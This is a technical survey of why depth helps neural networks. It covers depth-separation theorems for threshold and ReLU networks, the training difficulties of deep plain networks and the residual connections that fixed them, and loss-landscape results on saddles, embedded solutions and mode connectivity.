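The circuit questions still appear to be open in late 2026. Chen, Tal and Wang (2026) found a function for which threshold circuits with one hidden layer need roughly $n^{2.5}$ neurons on $n$ inputs. Nag (2026), in *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds for SYM∘THR and THR∘THR*, proved that such circuits need nearly $n^3$ connections for another function. Both bounds are polynomial, and a separation needs one that grows faster than every polynomial. In November, *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) still cited only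 polynomial bounds for threshold circuits with one or two hidden layers.

OpenAI's new lower bound for circuits with three layers of gates is much stronger, but *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) describes it as a result about AND and OR gates, which are weaker than threshold neurons. As of 7 October, the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) had 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science. Judging by their titles, none of them separates threshold circuits by depth.

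### Every layer can save exponentially many neurons

In August 2026, Safran proved a separation at every depth by using data that Vardi and Shamir's theorem does not cover. For every $d\ge2$ and $h\ge1$, he constructed a function with values between 0 and 1, together with a distribution of inputs, such that:

- a network with $h+1$ hidden layers of width at most $Cd^4$ computes the function exactly, where $C$ is a constant;
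- every network with $h$ hidden layers of width at most $2^d/(2dh)$ has an average squared error of at least 1/24, whatever its weights.

Answering ½ to every input gives an error of 1/12, so the smaller network can at best halve that error. With 100 inputs and $h=3$, the smaller network needs more than $2\times10^{27}$ neurons in some layer, while with one more layer a width of $C$ times 100 million is enough. The theorem doesn't establish a gap for small problems, since even if $C$ were 1, the gap would begin only at 24 inputs.

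The proof adds one layer at a time. It begins with the function $1-|x_1|$ on a cube, a ridge that a network with no hidden layer cannot approximate with error below 1/12. Each step shrinks the previous hard function and places $2^d$ copies of it in tiny cubes near the corners of a larger cube. Safran shifts the corners slightly so that no hyperplane touches more than $d$ of the tiny cubes. One extra hidden layer of width about $d^4$ can map every tiny cube back onto the original cube, as the tent map folds both halves of an interval onto the whole.

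A network without that extra layer has a problem. Each neuron in its first hidden layer switches on along one flat cut, so $w$ neurons touch at most $wd$ of the $2^d$ copies. On every other copy, each of these neurons is either on throughout or off throughout, so the whole first layer computes only weighted sums and merges into the next one. The network then faces the previous hard function with one layer fewer. Repeating this $h$ times leaves an error of at least

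$$\frac1{12}\left(1-\frac{wd}{2^d}\right)^h,$$

which is at least 1/24 when $w$ is at most $2^d/(2dh)$.

The construction uses an extreme scale. To keep flat cuts from touching too many copies, the copies must shrink by a factor of about $2^{d^3}$. Safran then stretches the inputs until the function has slopes of at most 1, which puts all the data at a distance of about $2^{hd^3}$ from the origin. Both figures hold up to a constant in the exponent. Shrinking the data into a unit ball instead would make the function exponentially steep. With ten inputs, $d^3$ is already 1,000, and the largest number a standard 64-bit format can hold is about $2^{1024}$.

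Safran considers the natural next target to be a proof that three hidden layers can need far fewer neurons than two on data at an ordinary scale, because this would not require a breakthrough in circuit complexity. He has already proved a version for networks that must compute a function exactly. His function on the cube $[-1,1]^d$ has slopes of at most $2\sqrt d$. A network with three hidden layers of widths at most $Cd^4$, $2d$ and 1 can compute it, but a network with two hidden layers needs at least $2^{d-1}/d$ neurons in its first hidden layer.

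The reason is that one hidden layer cannot compute the maximum of three numbers. Safran's function behaves like $\max(0,x,y)$ around $2^{d-1}$ points. Each of these points must lie exactly where some first-layer neuron switches on, or the first layer would again merge into the second, and no neuron can do this for more than $d$ points. So two hidden layers can represent this function, as they can every other, but only with exponential width. A narrower network might still approximate it very closely.

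In *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*, Krishnan and Mossel (2026) proved a trade-off between depth and width for inputs that are only 0s and 1s. They assign a prime number to each of $n$ inputs, and the target is the square root of the product of the primes whose inputs are 1. With the primes 2, 3 and 5, for example, the input (1, 0, 1) gives $\sqrt{10}$. A network with about $n$ layers of two neurons computes the target by multiplying in one square root per layer.

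The output of any ReLU network is a sum over paths from the inputs to the output, where each active path contributes the product of its weights. None of the square roots in the target's list of $2^n$ values is a sum of rational multiples of the others, so the network needs at least $2^n$ paths. With $h$ hidden layers of width $w$, $w^{h+1}$ must therefore be at least about $2^n$. For 100 inputs and nine hidden layers, the width must be at least about 1,000.

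This bound depends on infinite precision. If the output only has to be correct to a polynomial number of binary digits, threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can compute it. Krishnan and Mossel also showed that a similar depth separation for yes-or-no outputs, with weights of limited precision, would imply new lower bounds for threshold circuits.

### Whether trained networks use the saving

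Functions with 512 teeth, or with all their data at astronomical distances, look contrived. The sawtooth is less artificial than it seems, though, because it helps with multiplication. Dmitry Yarotsky used the following identity in 2017, in which $T^{(j)}$ stands for $j$ tent maps in a row and $x$ lies between 0 and 1:

$$x^2=x-\sum_{j=1}^{\infty}\frac{T^{(j)}(x)}{4^j}.$$

The first ten terms take 29 neurons in ten layers and approximate $x^2$ with an error of at most 0.00000024. One hidden layer needs 1,024 neurons to produce the same broken line. But the advantage is large only when high accuracy is required. For an error of 0.001, four terms are enough and take 11 neurons, while one hidden layer needs 16. The same method also approximates products, since $2xy=(x+y)^2-x^2-y^2$.

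A more serious objection is that typical weights produce far fewer regions than the maximum. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) cites a 2019 bound by Boris Hanin and David Rolnick on the average number of regions for random weights. Up to a constant factor, the bound is the number of neurons raised to the power of the number of inputs, however the neurons are arranged in layers. For 40 neurons and two inputs, that is around 1,600 regions, while well-chosen weights can produce 875,000 with the same neurons in four layers.

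The sawtooth is sensitive to those well-chosen weights. If each tent reaches a height of only 0.4 instead of 1, its output never reaches the middle of the next tent, so each repetition only produces a smaller copy of a single tent. The weight settings that use depth this way may therefore take up very little of weight space.

Lower bounds on size also don't show that training would find the deep solution, as Zhao cautions about Telgarsky's theorem. They don't show that the functions deep networks learn in practice are hard for shallow ones either, and on Ba and Caruana's speech task those functions weren't.

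### Counting the size of weights instead of neurons

Modern networks often have more weights than training examples, so the number of neurons may not be the measure of complexity that matters. In *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, Nakhleh and Nowak (2026) allowed any width and measured complexity by the size of the weights. For a ReLU network, they multiply the absolute values of the weights along each path from input to output, then sum over all paths. The complexity of a function at a given depth is the smallest such sum among networks of that depth that compute it.

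For functions of one input between $-1$ and 1, depth then makes little difference. The cost of a network with one hidden layer is never more than twice that of a deeper one for the same function. Most of the cost of one hidden layer comes from the total change in slope, which is the sizes of all the bends added together. Nakhleh and Nowak add a term for the function's height and slope at each end of the interval. Applying ReLU never increases the resulting sum. It flattens the parts of the graph below zero, which can create a bend where the graph crosses zero. But the flattening removes at least as much bending, or slope at an end, as the new bend adds. Further layers therefore can't build up more bending than one layer could at twice the cost.

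The sawtooth with 1,024 pieces has 1,023 bends, and its slope changes by 2,048 at each one, so its cost is at least 1,047,552 at every depth. A deep network needs fewer neurons to represent it, but the products of its weights are large, because each tent map doubles the slope and ten in a row multiply it by 1,024. A similar bound holds for functions of several inputs. If such a function has a cost of at most 1 on the unit ball, its slope can change by a total of at most 2 along any line through the centre, whatever the depth.

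Depth has an advantage under other measures of weight size. Weight decay, commonly used in training, penalises the sum of the squared weights. That sum is about 380 for the ten-layer sawtooth and about 4.2 million for the version with one hidden layer. The gap arises because the effects of weights multiply across layers. Doubling every weight in a network with ten hidden layers and no biases multiplies its output by 2,048 but only quadruples the sum of squares. In 2024, Suzanna Parkinson and colleagues showed a similar gap in the sum of squares for functions that need exponential width with one hidden layer but only polynomial width with two. So whether depth gives an advantage depends on which measure training keeps low.

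With more than one input, a second hidden layer can help even by Nakhleh and Nowak's measure. For the pyramid $\max(0,\,a-|x_1|-\dots-|x_d|)$, the measure is finite with two hidden layers and infinite with one. Nakhleh and Nowak left open whether a third hidden layer ever lowers the measure of a function.

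## From 2015: why deeper networks were harder to train, and what fixed it

While theorists were proving how many neurons an extra layer can save, engineers found that adding layers to a working network often made it worse. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained plain convolutional networks, in which each layer feeds only the next, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. One network had 20 layers of weights and the other had 56 (and so 55 hidden layers). The deeper network made more errors on both the training images and the test images.

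Overfitting can't explain this, because an overfitted network does well on its training images. The deeper network could also have done at least as well as the 20-layer one, because its first layers could copy that network and the remaining layers could pass their inputs along unchanged. ReLU allows this because its outputs are never negative, and a second ReLU doesn't change nonnegative numbers. Gradient descent therefore failed to find a solution that was known to exist. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories, a 34-layer plain network also had a higher training error than an 18-layer one, and training for three times as long did not remove the problem.

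### Vanishing and exploding gradients

Researchers already knew one reason why deep networks are hard to train. Gradient descent adjusts a weight in an early layer according to how a small change to it would affect the loss. That change passes through every later layer, and each layer multiplies it by some factor. In a chain with one neuron per layer, the factor is the neuron's weight times the slope of its nonlinear function. If every factor is 0.9, fifty layers multiply the change by about 0.005, so the gradient vanishes and the early layers barely learn. If every factor is 1.1, they multiply it by about 117, so the gradient explodes and the steps become too large for stable training.

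Gradients shrink quickly in deep sigmoid networks because the slope of the standard sigmoid function is never more than ¼. Backpropagation from the last layer of a 30-layer network to the first multiplies the gradient by 29 of these slopes, whose product is at most about $3\times10^{-18}$. In a numerical example in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the gradient at the first layer of such a network was $2\times10^{-19}$ times the gradient at the last.

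In wider networks the factors are matrices, called Jacobians. The Jacobian of layer $l$ is $J_l=D_lW_l$, where $W_l$ holds the weights and $D_l$ the slopes of the nonlinear function. The gradient at the first layer depends on the product $J_L\cdots J_2J_1$. A matrix can stretch a vector in some directions and shrink it in others, by factors called its singular values. Xiao, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs*, explain that the average squared singular value of each layer's Jacobian must be 1, or the gradient will vanish or explode.

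Even that is not always enough, because individual values can differ widely from the average. Suppose each weight in a chain is drawn independently from the standard normal distribution. The average square of a weight is 1, so the average square of a product of fifty weights is also 1. But the average absolute value of a weight is only 0.80, so the average absolute value of the product is about 0.00001. A few very rare, enormous products keep the average square at 1, while almost every chain has a vanishing gradient.

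### Three repairs

The first fix was to choose the random initial weights more carefully. In 2010 Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio proposed making the variance of the weights inversely proportional to the width of the layers, so that signals stay roughly the same size from one layer to the next. Kaiming He and colleagues adapted the rule to ReLU, which sets about half of its inputs to zero, by doubling the variance. Andrew Saxe and colleagues recommended random orthogonal matrices, whose singular values all equal 1. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so a linear network initialized this way doesn't shrink or stretch its input in any direction, however deep it is.

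Training changes a network's weights, so good starting weights don't guarantee good weights later. Batch normalisation, which Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced in 2015, works throughout training. It rescales each neuron's input to the nonlinear function so that it has a standard mean and spread across a batch of examples.

He and colleagues used both repairs in their plain networks, but the deeper ones still did worse. They checked that the gradients had healthy sizes and concluded that vanishing gradients were unlikely to be the cause. They conjectured that deep plain networks converge exponentially slowly.

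Their own repair was the residual connection. A block of two layers computes some function $F(x)$ of its input, and the network then adds the input back:

$$y=F(x)+x.$$

To pass its input along unchanged, a block only needs to bring the weights of $F$ close to zero, which is easier than making two nonlinear layers reproduce their input. The connection adds no weights, so plain and residual networks of the same depth have the same size. These are their error rates on ImageNet's validation images:

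| Layers | Plain | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 28.54% | 25.03% |

The 34-layer residual network also had a lower training error than the 18-layer one. On CIFAR-10, the test error of residual networks fell from 8.75% with 20 layers to 6.43% with 110, while a plain network with 110 layers stayed above 60%. A residual network with 1,202 layers could still be trained to a training error below 0.1%, but its test error was 7.93%, worse than with 110 layers. He and colleagues attributed this to overfitting, since the network had 19.4 million weights but only 50,000 images to train on.

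With residual connections, the Jacobian of each block is the identity matrix plus the Jacobian of $F$, so the gradient can always pass back through the identity part. When *Introduction to Computer Vision* added them to the 30-layer sigmoid network, the gradient at the first layer was 1.05 times the gradient at the last.

Multiplying out these sums gives one term for every path through the network, where a path either goes through each block or skips it. The 110-layer network has 54 blocks, so it has $2^{54}$ paths. In 2016 Andreas Veit and colleagues argued that the short paths carry most of the gradient. For example, if each block multiplies the signal by 0.1 and all the contributions add up, paths through ten blocks or fewer carry 99% of the total. On this account, residual connections help by providing short paths rather than by making long ones trainable, so the network trains much as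 a shallower one would.

This leaves open why the plain networks failed when their gradients had healthy sizes. *ResNets Are Deeper Than You Think* (Mehmeti-Göpel and Wand, 2025) describes two other problems that deep plain networks can have. Their gradients can "shatter", varying almost at random between neighbouring parts of the input. Their last layer can also give nearly dependent outputs for different inputs, which makes the inputs hard to distinguish. *Transforming Rank* (2026) similarly treats residual connections mainly as a way to keep gradients from losing rank, rather than size, as they pass through the layers.

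Residual connections reduce the difficulty of training deeper networks but don't always remove it. *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) reports an experiment with simplified networks in which going from 32 to 44 layers multiplied the training loss by 3.54 in plain networks and by 1.51 in residual ones. Residual connections are now standard in transformers, the architecture behind large language models. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) credits them with largely solving the vanishing and exploding gradient problem, but finds that the later layers of such networks contribute too little. Each block adds to a running total that grows with depth, so a late block has to produce a very large output to change the total noticeably.

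### When extra layers speed up training

All these fixes address problems that depth causes in training. Arora, Cohen and Hazan (2018), in *On the Optimization of Deep Networks*, argued that depth can also speed up training. They studied deep linear networks, because adding a layer at least as wide as the input and output doesn't change which functions such a network can represent. Any speedup must therefore come from how depth affects the training process.

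Suppose a network has $N$ weight matrices, and so $N-1$ hidden layers, and a single output. The matrices multiply to one vector of weights, $w$. Let $g$ be the gradient that a single-layer network (with no hidden layer) would have at $w$, and let $g_w$ be the part of $g$ that points along $w$. If the learning rate $\eta$ is small and the weights of neighbouring layers start in balance, as they nearly do when all of them start close to zero, each step of gradient descent changes $w$ by

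$$-\eta\,\|w\|^{2-2/N}\big(g+(N-1)\,g_w\big).$$

With $N=1$ this is ordinary gradient descent. With more layers, the steps grow as $w$ moves away from zero, and they favour the direction $w$ already points in. Arora and colleagues call this a preconditioner, a transformation of the gradient before each step. The width of the hidden layers doesn't appear in the formula, and in their experiments layers of one neuron worked about as well as layers of 100.

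In one example, a network learns two separate weights whose correct values are 10 and 1, and the loss is the fourth power of the error. With a single layer, the learning rate must stay below 0.02, or the first weight diverges. The error of the second weight then shrinks by at most 2% per step, and by only 0.02% per step once it has fallen to 0.1. With one hidden layer, the steps grow with the length of $w$, which approaches 10 as the first weight nears its target. Steps for the second weight therefore become ten times as large at the same learning rate. Squared error doesn't cause this slowdown, because its highest safe learning rate doesn't depend on the targets.

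Experiments matched this. Arora and colleagues predicted ethanol concentrations from gas sensor readings, using 2,565 examples and the best learning rate for each network. When the loss was the squared error, extra layers slowed training slightly. When it was the fourth power of the error, they sped training up a lot. Gradient descent on a network with two hidden layers then trained faster than the established methods AdaGrad and AdaDelta did on a single-layer network. Adam, another standard method, was faster still, and extra layers sped it up too.

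The same formula shows why this can't continue indefinitely. When $w$ has length 0.01, a network with one hidden layer takes a step along $w$ 0.02 times as large as a single-layer network does, and a network with seven hidden layers takes one 0.0025 times as large. In the ethanol experiment, a network with seven hidden layers and near-zero starting weights was still stuck after 100,000 steps. When every matrix started near the identity, which resembles adding residual connections, the network began learning immediately.

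Arora and colleagues also replaced each fully connected weight matrix in a small convolutional network with two matrices. The new network had about 15% more weights and trained considerably faster on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks* (2024) presents adding linear layers like this as a practical way to train nonlinear networks faster.

### When extra layers slow training down

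Shamir (2018), in *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks*, proved the opposite for another simple case, a chain of single weights whose product must equal a negative target such as $-1$. The chain has no bad local minima, but with standard random starting weights, the number of training steps grows exponentially with the number of weights. The same is true when all the weights start close to 1.

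In the second case, the product starts positive, so at least one weight has to cross zero. At first all the weights fall together. The gradient for each weight contains the product of all the others, so when seven weights have fallen to 0.5, the gradient is about 1/64. With twenty weights it would be about 1/500,000. The weights then change very slowly until one becomes negative, after which training finishes quickly. For weights that start from a normal distribution, the product is tiny from the beginning, as in the chain of fifty weights above.

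This result depends on where the solution lies. Peter Bartlett and colleagues had proved that gradient descent is fast with squared error and square weight matrices that start at the identity, if the target is positive semidefinite, meaning roughly that it never reverses a direction. Shamir's experiments with two to eight 25-by-25 matrices and a target of minus the identity suggest that training time can grow exponentially with depth in wider networks too, depending on how widely the starting weights vary. Shamir noted that adaptive step sizes or random noise might avoid the problem.

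The two results are compatible because the extra factors in a product make steps larger when the overall weights are large and smaller when those weights are close to zero. Arora and colleagues studied a task where the larger steps help, while in Shamir's task the network has to pass through the region where steps are small. Neither result shows which effect dominates in nonlinear networks on real data. For plain networks, Shamir's theorem makes the conjecture of exponentially slow convergence more plausible.

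### Taking training out of the comparison

If a deep network does better only because it trains better, a shallow network should catch up when given enough help with training. Ba and Caruana, and Urban and colleagues, tested this by training shallow networks to copy the outputs of deep ones.

On speech, a shallow copy matched a deep network of the same size. The copies kept improving when Ba and Caruana trained them to imitate more accurate teachers, so they had not reached the limit of what they could represent. A shallow copy with 400,000 hidden neurons had an error rate of 20.0%, close to the 19.5% of a deep convolutional network, although it had about fourteen times as many weights. Ba and Caruana also found that shallow networks trained on the original labels began to overfit before they had learned functions as accurate as the deep networks'. The problem was therefore partly that training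 led them to worse solutions, rather than that it couldn't lower their training loss. The teacher's outputs help because they estimate how likely each possible sound is, information that the labels lack.

Their copies had a layer of 250 linear neurons between the input and the 400,000 ReLU neurons, a trick similar to the one Arora and colleagues later analysed. This sped up learning dramatically, but it also replaced a matrix of 738 million weights with two that together have about 100 million, so the speedup can't be credited to depth alone.

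On CIFAR-10, copying a teacher narrowed the accuracy gap between networks with one and four convolutional layers from about 7 points to about 5. With 10 million weights and the original labels, Urban and colleagues got 84.6% accuracy with one convolutional layer and 91.75% with four. When the same designs copied an ensemble of 16 deep networks, they reached 87.3% and 92.6%. Urban and colleagues searched carefully for good training settings, so poor tuning probably doesn't explain the remaining gap. It could still come from a limit of gradient descent that no choice of settings fixes.

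Xiao and colleagues made very deep networks easy to train. They built plain convolutional networks of up to 10,000 layers, with tanh as the nonlinear function and no batch normalisation or residual connections. Orthogonal starting weights kept the singular values close to 1. All the weights in a filter except those at its centre started at zero, so that each layer at first passed on each image position separately, without blurring it with its neighbours.

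A 4,000-layer network that started with ordinary random weights was still below 60% accuracy on MNIST after 90,000 training steps, while one that started with orthogonal weights reached 95% after 10,000. With the full method, networks of 1,250 to 10,000 layers all learned in about the same number of passes through the data, and the deepest reached 99% on MNIST and 82% on CIFAR-10.

Xiao and colleagues found that test accuracy levelled off after some tens or hundreds of layers, and that it fell with depth when the orthogonal weights were spread across the whole filter. Almost all of those networks reached 100% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, but the deepest did only slightly better on test images than a network without convolution. On this evidence, making a plain network trainable at great depth doesn't make the depth useful.

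Mehmeti-Göpel and Wand object that these networks hardly count as deep, because the method keeps each tanh neuron close to the middle of its curve, where the curve is almost a straight line. This is a fair caution against reading too much into the 10,000 layers, but the networks can't be entirely linear, since linear classifiers score far below the networks' 82% on CIFAR-10.

### Do residual networks only train better?

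Xiao and colleagues suspected that residual connections and batch normalisation improve the kind of function a network learns, as well as making it trainable. Mehmeti-Göpel and Wand developed this idea in 2025, showing that a plain network cannot in general reproduce a residual network of the same width and depth. A plain ReLU layer needs extra neurons to pass its input on unchanged, because ReLU would otherwise erase the negative values, and their construction doubles the width. The difference exists only at a fixed width, since two plain hidden layers of unlimited width can represent any ReLU network.

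Some evidence suggests that residual networks, besides being easier to train, also compute functions that suit real data better. In 2022 Guodong Zhang and colleagues reshaped the nonlinear functions of 101-layer plain networks to remove the known obstacles to training, and trained them with an optimiser that needs a lot of computation. The plain networks still trailed residual ones by more than one percentage point on ImageNet.

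To reduce the influence of training, Mehmeti-Göpel and Wand started from a trained plain 23-layer network with 76.4% accuracy on ImageNet. They trained it further with a penalty that pushed its ReLU neurons towards being linear. In one version, each channel (a group of neurons that share weights) could become linear on its own. Signals could then cross many nonlinear neurons on some paths and few on others, as in a residual network. In the other, whole layers had to become linear together, which left a shorter plain network where all paths had the same length.

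When the average path crossed fewer than 12 nonlinear neurons, the version with mixed path lengths was more accurate, and its advantage grew as the networks became shallower. When they repeated the experiment starting from a residual network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, the difference mostly disappeared, as expected if the benefit comes from having paths of different lengths.

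However, the comparison favours the mixed version. The channel-by-channel method can produce anything the layer-by-layer method can, so its best result can't be worse. It can also keep the most useful nonlinear neurons in every layer, which might help regardless of path length. Mehmeti-Göpel and Wand acknowledge that networks trained from scratch might behave differently.

Transformers may provide a cleaner test. In *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent on Learning Transformers with Residual Connections* (2025), transformers of 2, 6 and 10 layers reached a lower training error with residual connections than without them. With the connections, the error also fell as layers were added. *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026), however, describes transformers that train without residual connections by using orthogonal starting weights and the KL Shampoo optimiser. If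 such models can be made to train as well as those with residual connections, any remaining difference in test accuracy would have to come from the functions that the two designs favour.

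## From 2016: the shape of the set of good weights

Residual connections and careful starting weights made deep networks trainable, but it was still unclear why gradient descent, which can only move downhill, so seldom gets stuck. From 2016, theorists looked for the answer in the shape of the loss function. They asked whether extra layers add places to get stuck, whether good solutions are connected, and in how many directions the weights of a solution can change without increasing the loss.

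### Dead ends and flat saddles

A critical point is a setting of the weights at which the gradient is zero, so gradient descent stops there. It is a local minimum if no nearby setting has a lower loss, and a global minimum if no setting anywhere does. It is a saddle point if the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes how the loss curves around the point. A saddle point is called strict if its Hessian has a negative eigenvalue, which means that the loss curves downwards in some direction. Gradient descent escapes strict saddles fairly easily.

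In 1989 Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik proved, under some restrictions, that every local minimum of a linear network with one hidden layer is global. They conjectured the same for deeper linear networks. Kawaguchi's *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (2016) proved the conjecture for squared error, with any depth and layer widths, under mild conditions on the data. Every critical point of such a network is either a global minimum or a saddle.

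*Depth Creates No Bad Local Minima* (Lu and Kawaguchi, 2017) gave a simpler proof. The output of a linear network depends only on the product of its weight matrices. When this product has the highest rank that the narrowest layer allows, small changes to the matrices can produce any small change to the product within the same limit on rank. So if a slightly different product would have a lower loss, slightly different weights would too, and the current weights are not a local minimum. When the rank is lower, Lu and Kawaguchi first adjust the matrices slightly to raise it without changing the loss. This reduces the problem to choosing a single matrix of limited rank, which they show has no bad local minima. *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss* (2017) extends the result to every convex, differentiable loss, provided that every hidden layer is at least as wide as the input or the output,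 whichever is narrower.

Depth does change the saddles. Kawaguchi showed that with one hidden layer every saddle is strict, meaning that the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue there, but that with two or more hidden layers some saddles are not. With three or more weights, the chain of single weights whose product must be 1 has a non-strict saddle where all the weights are zero. If the loss is half the squared error, raising every weight from 0 to 0.1 lowers it by about 0.01 with two weights, 0.001 with three and 0.00000001 with eight. A chain of eight weights has seven hidden layers, the depth at which the ethanol network of Arora and colleagues stalled when its weights started near zero.

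Weight decay can turn such a saddle into a bad local minimum. Suppose we add 0.05 times the sum of the squared weights to the loss of the chain. With two weights, raising both from 0 to a small $t$ still lowers the loss, because the penalty of $0.1t^2$ is smaller than the gain of about $t^2$. With three weights, the penalty is $0.15t^2$ and the gain is only about $t^3$, so the loss rises at first and falls below its starting value only when $t$ exceeds about 0.15. The point where all three weights are zero is then a bad local minimum, however small the penalty is. So the theorem that depth creates no bad minima holds for the plain loss but not for the loss with weight decay that people often use.

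Training noise can push a network's weights over such low barriers. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) measured how long training took to leave a low-rank state in a three-layer model. The escape time grew exponentially as the learning rate fell, which is what we would expect if noise had to push the weights over a barrier.

Kawaguchi extended the theorem from linear to ReLU networks by assuming that each path through the network is active or inactive at random, independently of the input and the weights. Averaged over this randomness, the ReLU network is linear, but in a real network the input and the weights determine which paths are active. Real ReLU networks do have bad local minima. If every neuron in one hidden layer is inactive on all the training examples, the output is the same for every example, and small changes to the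 weights before that layer have no effect. If that output is also the best constant, no small change to the weights lowers the training loss. A deeper network has more layers where this can happen.

### Shallow landscapes inside deeper ones

The landscape of a deeper network also contains the critical points of shallower ones. Bai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Embedding Principle in Depth for the Loss Landscape Analysis*, proved this for fully connected networks whose nonlinear function has a straight segment, as ReLU does. They take a critical point of the shallower network and insert an extra hidden layer in three steps:

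1. They leave the weights of all other layers alone, except those of the layer directly after the new one.
2. They choose the new layer's weights and biases so that, on every training example, each new neuron stays on the straight part of its nonlinear function. The new layer then computes only weighted sums.
3. They choose the next layer's weights so that the two layers together compute what the one layer computed before.

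Suppose a neuron with output $h$ feeds into the next layer as $3h$. Because $h$ comes from a ReLU, it is never negative, so an inserted neuron can compute $\sigma(h+1)=h+1$, and the next layer can use $3\sigma(h+1)-3$. If the inserted neuron has weight 2 and bias 5 instead, the next layer can use $1.5\,\sigma(2h+5)-7.5$. The new neuron's weight and bias can each take any positive value, so one point in the shallow network's weight space becomes a two-dimensional surface in the deeper network's.

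All the gradients on this surface are still zero. The new layer passes signals on linearly, so the gradients of the untouched weights don't change. Two layers have replaced one, and their gradients are combinations of the old layer's gradient, which was zero. The construction works whenever the inserted layer is at least as wide as the narrower of its two neighbours.

A point where training gets stuck in a shallow network may not be one where it gets stuck in a deeper network. Bai and colleagues trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer of two neurons until it reached a critical point with no negative curvature. After they lifted this point to two and three hidden layers, the Hessian had one and two clearly negative eigenvalues, respectively, so the extra layers had created directions in which the loss decreases.

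Trained networks do seem to pass near these inherited points. When Bai and colleagues fitted a simple curve, a tanh network with three hidden layers stalled at the same loss as one with a single hidden layer and computed almost the same function. During the stall, its first two hidden layers were nearly linear. They also trained a network with ten hidden layers of 50 tanh neurons on MNIST, and five of the layers were almost linear. Merging these left a network with five hidden layers and reduced test accuracy only from 95.4% to 95.27%. These are small tasks, and MNIST hardly requires ten layers, but the results show that some solutions in a deep network's weight space compute nearly the same function as a shallower network.

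Wide networks also contain narrower ones, by an earlier embedding principle that is stronger than the one for depth. Adding neurons to a layer can preserve the whole function, with any nonlinearity, whereas inserting a layer preserves the outputs only on and around the training examples. The inherited surfaces shrink as the number of examples grows, because the inserted layer's neurons have to stay on the straight segments of their nonlinearity for every example.

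### Paths between solutions

Two networks trained from different random starting weights end up far apart in weight space, and researchers long pictured them at the bottoms of separate valleys. In 2018, two groups found paths between such networks along which the loss stays almost as low as at the ends, a property now called mode connectivity. In *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, Felix Draxler and colleagues connected two trained networks with a chain of points and moved the points to lower the loss. Timur Garipov and colleagues fixed the ends of a curve at two trained networks and trained the part in between.

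The theorems that explain this connectedness rely mainly on width. If the first hidden layer has at least one more neuron than there are training examples, the weights below any given loss form a connected set, at any depth. For a network with one hidden layer, this condition can't be relaxed, since a layer with exactly as many neurons as examples can give disconnected sets. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so the theorem requires at least 60,001 neurons in the first hidden layer, far more than people use.

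Nguyen, Bréchet and Mondelli (2021), in *When Are Solutions Connected in Deep Networks?*, showed that a second hidden layer can relax the requirement. For $N$ examples, on the order of $\sqrt N$ neurons in each of the last two hidden layers is enough, because the number of weights between them is then on the order of $N$. With ten outputs, 60,000 examples and half the neurons of the last hidden layer set aside, about 3,100 neurons in each of the two layers satisfy their condition.

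The guarantee is weaker, however, because the theorem connects only pairs of solutions whose hidden layers already represent the data well. The examples must have different representations in every hidden layer. It must also be possible to remove some neurons from the last hidden layer and refit the output weights without increasing the loss much.

The proof frees up neurons by setting all their incoming and outgoing weights to zero. Any other neuron in the layer can then be moved into an empty neuron's place in three steps, none of which changes the network's output. First, the empty neuron's incoming weights change to match the other neuron's. Then the outgoing weights shift gradually from the other neuron to the empty one, and finally the other neuron's incoming weights go to zero. Nguyen and colleagues empty up to half of each layer in both solutions, then rebuild the second solution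 in the emptied neurons of the first. The loss along the path stays low if a smaller network, trained afresh on half of each layer's neurons, can do the task.

Trained networks passed this test at much smaller widths than the theorem requires. Nguyen and colleagues trained networks with ten hidden layers of 245 neurons on MNIST, and networks with five layers of 500 on CIFAR-10, and found paths between solutions along which the loss stayed close to that of the solutions. With two hidden layers, about 200 neurons per layer were enough on MNIST and about 500 on CIFAR-10.

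They left open whether the solution sets of a deep network with several layers of about $\sqrt N$ neurons are always connected, or whether only the solutions that training finds are connected. If the sets are always connected, depth would make the landscape better connected than any single hidden layer of that width could.

### Barriers on the straight line

Connecting two solutions with a straight line is a harder test, and depth seems to be a disadvantage here. The barrier between two networks is the largest amount by which the loss along the line exceeds the linear interpolation between the losses at its ends. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, measured it for more than 3,000 trained networks. When they kept the width of fully connected networks at 1,024 and increased the number of hidden layers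 from one to eight, the barrier rose quickly.

| Network | MNIST | SVHN (house numbers) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| VGG16 (plain convolutional) | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| ResNet18 (residual) | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

A network that guesses at random is wrong 90% of the time with ten categories and 99% of the time with 100. The barriers of the deep networks are about this high, so a network halfway between two good ones is no better than guessing.

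Some of this reflects the order of the neurons rather than the functions the networks compute. Two networks may learn the same features in a different order, and averaging their weights then mixes unrelated neurons. Entezari and colleagues conjectured that for wide enough networks, reordering the neurons of one to match the other removes the barrier between almost any two solutions. After reordering, almost all trained networks would then lie in one valley.

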